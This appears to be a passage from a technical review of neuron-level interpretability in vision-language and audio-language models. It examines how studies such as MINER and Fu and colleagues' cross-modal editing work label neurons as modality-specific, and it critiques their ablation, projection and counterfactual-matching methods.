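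It remains unclear whether these neurons represent the emotion or make the model more likely to choose the answer that names it. The models answered with the letter of an option, and Zhao and colleagues shuffled the options, so a neuron couldn't produce these results by promoting a fixed letter or the word "anger". But it could still promote whichever option contained "anger". Zeroing such neurons would make the model less likely to choose anger for *any* face, so accuracy would fall on angry faces and rise slightly on the others, as it did in four of the six rows. Amplifying them would do the reverse, which also fits the results.

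Zhao and colleagues accept that neurons in the late layers may combine evidence from the face or voice with the choice of a category. They could test this by reporting how often the model answers "anger" for faces that aren't angry. If the neurons carry evidence about the face, zeroing them should make the model worse at telling angry faces from others, as well as less likely to answer "anger". They could also ask the model a question that depends on the emotion but doesn't list any emotions, such as whether the person would probably welcome a joke.

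The speech recordings contain words as well as tone of voice, so some of the neurons found using speech may respond to what people said. Comparing recordings of the same sentence in different tones would separate the effects of words and tone. It would also show whether the concept shared by voices and faces is an emotion or a type of situation that people talk about.

The results also concern large sets of neurons. The sets for the same emotion in speech and faces overlapped more than the sets for different emotions, but even the matching sets shared only a small proportion of their neurons, so it is surprising that they could replace each other so well. Perhaps the few shared neurons cause most of the effect, in which case some of them may respond to anger in either modality. Or the remaining neurons in each set may also affect the other modality, but rank too low there for the method to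 select them. Zeroing only the shared neurons, and then only the rest, would distinguish these possibilities and give researchers a much shorter list of single neurons to test.

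## Modality-specific neurons and comparisons across modalities

A modality-specific neuron contributes to a model's behaviour on one modality, such as images, but contributes little on others. Researchers often give this label to neurons that are active on one kind of input, without checking how ablating them affects the model's behaviour on other kinds.

### Labels based on activity and on ablation

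An activity label compares how often or how strongly a neuron responds at image tokens and at text tokens. An ablation label compares the damage that removing the neuron does to questions about pictures and to questions about text. Invented results for four neurons show how the two can disagree. The first two columns give the share of tokens at which the neuron is active:

| | Image tokens | Text tokens | Drop on picture questions | Drop on text questions |
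|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 60% | 0% | 15 points | 0 points |
| Neuron 2 | 60% | 0% | 0 points | 0 points |
| Neuron 3 | 0% | 40% | 15 points | 0 points |
| Neuron 4 | 60% | 5% | 15 points | 15 points |

Both methods label neuron 1 as image-specific. Neuron 2 responds only to images, but the model doesn't depend on it. Neuron 3 seems to be a text neuron but matters only for images. This can happen because attention moves information from the image to the words of the question, where the neuron uses it. Neuron 4 rarely responds to text, but the model depends on those few responses.

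If a neuron's activation is exactly zero on every text prompt, setting it to zero cannot affect the answers to those prompts. For neuron 1, therefore, only the damage to performance on pictures adds evidence beyond the activity label.

A direction in activation space can be distinctive of images without helping the model use them. *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (2026) examined such directions, rather than neurons, in the output of the adapter, the layer that passes image information to the language model. It labelled a direction modality-specific if activity along it did not match the pattern for text. Removing these directions should hurt the model if it relies on them to understand images. For image encoders whose output did not already resemble text, removing them improved the language model's predictions. In a model whose encoder output did resemble text, only 14 of 100 directions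 counted as modality-specific, and removing them changed the loss by less than 1%.

### The MINER study

Huang, Huo and colleagues (2024) describe their study, *MINER*, as the first search for modality-specific neurons in models of this kind. They examined Qwen2-VL, which accepts images and video, and Qwen2-Audio, which accepts sound. They divided each prompt's tokens by modality and scored every feed-forward neuron for each modality, using measures such as its average and maximum activation. They then set the highest-scoring neurons, about 2% of the total, to zero.

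The most damaging selection lowered Qwen2-VL's average score over its benchmarks from 0.56 to 0.24, while masking a random 2% had no effect. This is good evidence that the selected neurons are important. Two of the other selections show why it isn't evidence of modality specificity:

| Neurons selected using | Test | Intact | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | Reading text in pictures | 0.90 | 0.80 |
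| Image captions | Questions about videos | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Image captions | Text-only exam questions | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Speech recordings | Transcribing speech | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Speech recordings | Classifying sounds such as coughs | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| Speech recordings | Text-only exam questions | 0.40 | 0.01 |

Neurons selected with image captions mattered more for text-only questions than for reading text in pictures. The model transcribed speech almost as well without the neurons selected with speech recordings, but it got almost none of the text-only questions right. That score is far below guessing, which suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, as happened when Cui and colleagues removed the neurons shared by two models.

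These results don't show that image-specific neurons are absent either. The captioning and transcription prompts also contain written instructions, and Huang and colleagues masked the neurons for all modalities together. Their selection method also doesn't require specificity. A neuron only needs a high score for a modality to be selected for it, so one with large activations on every kind of token could be selected for all of them.

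Their comparison of scoring methods also shows that activity can be a poor predictor of the effect of ablation. Masking neurons selected by how often they were active left the score at 0.88 or 0.89, compared with 0.90 for random neurons. The most damaging combination of methods, which used average and maximum activation and did not require a set number of neurons from each modality, lowered the score to 0.17. This again suggests that the damage came from neurons with unusually large activations.

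Huang and colleagues also masked the neurons for text, images and special tokens, separately or in combination, and found that captions got worse as they masked more groups. To test specificity, they would also have needed a text-only task, to see whether the image neurons mattered more for captions and the text neurons more for the text-only task.

Han and colleagues used this crossed design for their 46 language-model tasks and also read what the ablated models wrote. Ablating language neurons caused grammatical errors but left the models' reasoning mostly intact, while ablating neurons for physical reasoning led the models to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. A similar check on a vision-language model could distinguish a model that misdescribes a picture fluently from one that can no longer write a caption.

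### How paired input hides a deficit

Many benchmarks for vision-language models give the same information in the image and the text. In the two-neuron network with output $\min(1, h_1 + h_2)$, let $h_1$ be 1 when the image shows a dog and $h_2$ be 1 when the text mentions one. An output of 1 means the network reports a dog.

| Input | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Intact | $h_1$ ablated | $h_2$ ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
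| Photograph and text | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Photograph only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Text only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When both cues are present, ablating either neuron alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tested only paired inputs would conclude that neither neuron matters. When only the photograph shows the dog, ablating $h_1$ leaves $\min(1, 0 + 0) = 0$, and the network no longer detects the dog. Testing the cues separately reveals a perfect crossed double dissociation, in which each neuron is necessary for one cue but not the other. In practice, separating the cues also requires keeping the word "dog" out of the written question.

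Paired input can also make a change to the model look more complete than it is. Suppose a model decides between an old and a new answer by adding the contributions of an image route and a text route, and gives the new answer if the sum is positive. Each route starts at −1, in favour of the old answer. A researcher edits the image route so that it contributes +3:

| Input | Image route | Text route | Sum | Answer |
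|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and text | +3 | −1 | +2 | New |
| Image only | +3 | 0 | +3 | New |
| Text only | 0 | −1 | −1 | Old |

On paired input the edit seems to have replaced the old answer, although the text route still produces it.

### Edits that fail on text alone

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, looked for this failure in InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL. They wrote three versions of questions about the same facts: one with only text, such as "What is a common name for Abutilon theophrasti?", one with a photograph that asked about "the plant in the photo", and one with both the photograph and the name.

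They ranked the feed-forward neurons for each version and compared the highest-ranked ones. In InstructBLIP, the top 50 for text-only questions and the top 50 for questions with an unnamed subject in the image had an overlap of only 0.018, or at most about two shared neurons on average. For the top 1,000, the overlap was 0.022. Adding the subject's name to the image question made little difference, with an overlap of about 0.93 between the two image versions. In Qwen-VL, the overlap between the text and image versions was around 0.3.

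Fu and colleagues conclude that the models keep knowledge about the same subject in separate pathways for each modality. Their scores can't establish this because, like those of Pan and colleagues, they are projections onto output words, not interventions. The scores leave out a neuron's effects through later layers, which matter most for neurons in early layers, where many of InstructBLIP's image-triggered neurons were.

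The examples also raise doubts about what the scores measure. For a question about which country the Angora rabbit comes from, InstructBLIP's top text-triggered neuron promoted the names of countries, but its top image-triggered neuron promoted "hole", "golf" and "course", which are unrelated to rabbits or countries. For another question, whose answer was "New World warbler", the top text-triggered neuron promoted "war", "Ward" and "Walker". It seems to have ranked highly because it promotes words that begin like "warbler".

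The edits are better evidence, since they change the model. Fu and colleagues tested several existing editing methods on the text-only and paired questions. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the edited model gave exactly the new answer:

| Model | Method | Text only | Image and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | External memory | 28.1 | 99.6 |
| InstructBLIP | Neuron editing | 68.3 | 86.5 |
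| InstructBLIP | Fine-tuning | 98.2 | 99.4 |
| LLaVA | External memory | 26.6 | 99.6 |
| LLaVA | Neuron editing | 92.7 | 97.0 |
| LLaVA | Fine-tuning | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Qwen-VL | External memory | 27.8 | 99.8 |
| Qwen-VL | Neuron editing | 79.8 | 92.3 |
| Qwen-VL | Fine-tuning | 98.2 | 98.8 |

The largest failures are weak evidence about where a model stores facts. The external-memory method keeps the new facts outside the model and uses a classifier to decide when to apply them, so it can fail because the classifier doesn't recognise the text-only question. Neuron editing is more relevant, and its success on text alone was 18 points lower in InstructBLIP but only 4 points lower in LLaVA. Ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights more broadly, transferred almost completely. But it also changed many unrelated answers, so it may have made the new answer more likely whatever the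 question.

Fu and colleagues' own method edits the text-triggered and image-triggered neurons in separate stages, and the results after the first stage bear most directly on their conclusion:

| Model | Neurons edited | Text only | Image and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | Image-triggered | 86.7 | 84.0 |
| InstructBLIP | Text-triggered | 88.7 | 60.7 |
| LLaVA | Image-triggered | 63.9 | 88.5 |
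| LLaVA | Text-triggered | 65.9 | 25.8 |

In InstructBLIP, the image-triggered and text-triggered neurons barely overlapped (0.018), yet editing only the image-triggered neurons corrected answers to text-only questions as often as answers to questions paired with an image. Those neurons must have been active enough on text-only questions to affect the answer, even though they did not rank in the top 50. The pathways are much less separate than the small overlap suggests. In LLaVA, the same edit worked less well on text alone, and editing the text-triggered neurons usually failed when the image was present. These results are better evidence for partly separate pathways than the overlap is.

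Fu and colleagues could test necessity by ablating the text-triggered neurons on image questions, and the image-triggered neurons on text questions, without editing anything.

### Matched tasks in images and text

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, compared modalities using estimated effects on the answer instead of projections. They built five tasks that each come in an image version and a text version:

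| Task | Image version | Text version |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | A picture of several objects | A list of words such as "book tree book cup" |
| Arithmetic | A picture of a written sum | The sum as text |
| Spatial order | Four coloured objects in a scene | A sentence listing their colours in order |
| Factual recall | A photograph of a person or landmark | The name |
| Sentiment | A picture of a scene | A description of the scene |

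They tested Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. For each task and modality, they scored attention heads and single feed-forward neurons at each position, using attribution patching with gradients averaged over five steps. They then kept the smallest circuit that reproduced more than 80% of the model's preference for the right answer. On average, the circuits contained 7% of the components for text and 15% for images.

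Nikankin and colleagues split each circuit by position. The *data* part works on the image or the text that replaces it, the *question* part works on the words of the question, and the *answer* part works at the last position. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index $J$ and corrected it for chance:

$$\text{corrected overlap} = \frac{J - J_{\text{random}}}{1 - J_{\text{random}}}$$

The overlap between image and text circuits averaged 18%. It was close to zero for the data parts, 12% for the question parts and 38% for the answer parts. Zero here means no more overlap than chance. Large circuits share some components by chance. For example, two random sets that each contain 20% of all components would have a Jaccard index of $0.04/0.36$, or about 0.11.

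The 12% figure is the most surprising, because the question is worded almost identically in both versions. But different components may still do the same thing, so Nikankin and colleagues tested this by swapping parts between the circuits. For example, they ran the model on a text prompt, keeping the text circuit's data and answer parts but replacing its question part with the image circuit's. They then checked whether the model still gave the right answer.

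Swapping either the question parts or the answer parts had little effect, averaged over both directions. Swapping the data parts did as much harm as replacing them with random components, even though Nikankin and colleagues let the swapped data components work at every data position, which should have made the swap easier.

The low overlap in the question parts may partly reflect how the method selects components. If 100 neurons can carry the same information and the circuit needs only some of them, small differences in the scores decide which ones it includes. Two circuits found from separate halves of the text prompts might then also overlap only partly, and measuring that overlap would show how much of the difference is due to modality. The scores are also approximate, and the averages combine neurons with attention heads, so 18% isn't an estimate of the proportion of neurons the two modalities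 share.

Another intervention supports the idea that the main difference lies in how the models process the data. Nikankin and colleagues found that activations at image tokens become more like those for the matching text in later layers, often after the model has already moved information to the question. They copied these later activations back into earlier layers and ran the model again. Accuracy on the image tasks rose by 4.6 points on average, about a third of the gap between images and text. They tried many combinations of layers and reported the best, so selection probably accounts for some of the gain. But the same procedure usually helped less on text prompts, which suggests that extra processing alone doesn't explain the gain.

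### Why different neurons can do the same job

Later layers read only the sum of what the neurons contribute. If one neuron responds to photographs of dogs, another responds to the word "dog", and both have the output weights $v$, their joint contribution is

$$h_1 v + h_2 v = (h_1 + h_2)\,v$$

Suppose one neuron activates on photographs of dogs, another activates on the word "dog", and both write the same vector $v$. A photograph of a dog gives $(1 + 0)\,v$ and the word gives $(0 + 1)\,v$, so the later layers receive the same signal in both cases, with no information about which neuron produced it. Training could favor such pairs because the vectors for image patches and for words differ in the early layers. Detecting a dog in each may therefore require different input weights, but the model can use the same later layers to infer that a dog can bark.

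In this example, the first neuron, $h_1$, is selective for dogs only in photographs and necessary only for questions about photographs, but it can be sufficient in both modalities. If a researcher sets $h_1$ to 1 while the model reads a sentence about a cat, the later layers receive the dog signal, even though $h_1$ would not respond to the sentence without this intervention.

It is therefore more accurate to say that the first neuron detects dogs in photographs and passes on a signal that later layers also receive from text. Saying that it encodes dogs is too broad, and saying that it encodes the *look* of dogs is too narrow. The concept is better identified with the direction $v$ than with either neuron. To support the claim about the first neuron, the researcher needs to test its inputs in each modality separately and its effect on the output in both.

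In Nikankin and colleagues' experiment, many neurons in the question part of the image circuit may be shared neurons that merely rank higher for images. When these components are swapped into the text circuit and run on a text prompt, the hybrid circuit still answers correctly, so they must respond usefully to text. But the swaps tested large groups, so they can't show which individual neurons could replace each other.

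### Matching an image counterfactual to a text one

To compare a neuron's effects on images and on text, a researcher needs image and text counterfactuals that change the same concept. In a sentence, she can replace "dog" with "cat" and leave every other word unchanged. Replacing a dog with a cat in a photograph also changes the animal's outline, its shadow and often its surroundings. A neuron that responds to any of these visual changes could look like a dog neuron on images but not on text.

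Positions are also difficult to match. The word "dog" may occupy one token while the dog in the photograph covers 100 patches, so no single patch corresponds to the word. Nikankin and colleagues could match positions in the questions and answers but had to ignore position when comparing the data parts.

The number of tokens also affects the size of a neuron's measured effect. Suppose a neuron adds 0.02 to the logit difference at each of 100 image patches and 0.5 at the word "dog". Ablating it at every position removes 2 on the image and 0.5 on the text, so it looks four times as important for images. Ablating it at one token in each case would suggest that it is 25 times as important for text. One remedy is to patch the whole region that represents the dog and divide the neuron's indirect effect by the total effect in the same modality:

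$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{indirect effect through the neuron}}{\text{total effect of changing the concept}}$$

If a neuron accounts for 2 of a total effect of 10 on images and 0.5 of a total effect of 1 on text, its share is 20% on images and 50% on text. These shares are comparable only if both total effects come from the same change of concept.

Nikankin and colleagues carefully matched their prompts. They used only names that made the text prompt the right length, cut scene descriptions to exactly 20 tokens, and checked by hand that generated pictures contained the right number of objects. They also removed photographs that revealed the answer, such as a basketball player holding a ball. Some differences remained. The text for the spatial task gave only the objects' colours, while the pictures also showed their shapes. And because they chose counterfactual prompts at random from those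 with a different answer, a photograph of one athlete could be paired with one that also differed in background, clothing and lighting.

Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Images Speak Louder than Words*, show how poorly matched changes to text and images can affect a conclusion. They studied gender bias in GLIP, a model that finds objects from a written list of categories in a picture. For each object, they compared how often GLIP wrongly reported it in pictures of men and in pictures of women, then added up the differences. They removed gender from the text by replacing "man" or "woman" with "person", and from the image by masking all the pixels that showed a person.

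On the MSCOCO dataset, the image change lowered the bias score by 32.57% and the text change by 15.48%. Weng and colleagues conclude that images contribute more than twice as much to the bias as text. But the changed text still mentioned a person, while the changed image no longer showed one. Masking also removed clothing and posture, and it may have made GLIP report fewer objects overall. If masking halved every rate of false reports, it would also halve the differences between men and women, even if gender played no part in the change.

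Weng and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias with changes to text and images that were more closely matched. For text, they averaged the model's features for the original words with those for the gender-swapped words. For images, they averaged the features for the original picture with those for a copy in which they had replaced the face with one of the other gender. This lowered the bias by 22.0% for images and 7.8% for text. Images therefore still mattered more in a fairer comparison, at least for GLIP. However, pasting in a prepared face can also change a picture in unintended ways.

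The study measured indirect effects through all the attention heads up to a given layer together, so it doesn't identify single neurons that carry the bias. The ratio between the modalities also depended on where it was measured. In the part of the model that combines images and text, the indirect effects were 18.1% of the bias for the image change and 13.2% for the text change, a much smaller difference than in the inputs.

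Even perfectly matched inputs leave another problem, because text can change how a model represents an image. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, placed a question before a picture of coloured shapes and examined the activations at the image tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. From the middle layers onwards, a probe could predict from a shape's tokens whether the question referred to that shape. When they replaced the question with an empty prompt or a plain list of the shapes, the probe did no better than chance.

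The models also use this information. Song and colleagues found the direction that separates shapes the question refers to from other shapes, and added it to the representation of a shape the question did not refer to. A model that had correctly counted one green shape could then answer "two". In Qwen2.5-VL, this changed the answer to about 60% of counting questions and nearly all questions of some other kinds, more often than adding random directions did.

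In a separate experiment, they froze the activations at the relevant shape's tokens after a given layer, which made the model less confident in its answer. They attribute this to the loss of features that the question would have strengthened. This is weaker evidence than the result of adding the direction, because freezing the activations blocks all later processing at those tokens, including processing unrelated to the question.

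A neuron that is active only at image tokens can carry information from the text. If a researcher copies its activation from a run with one question into a run with another, she may transfer information about the question as well as the image. To avoid this, she can use the same question in both runs. In models where each token receives information only from earlier ones, she can instead put the image first, so that the question can't affect the image tokens. She would then need to repeat the experiment with the question first to learn whether the neuron plays the same role in that order.
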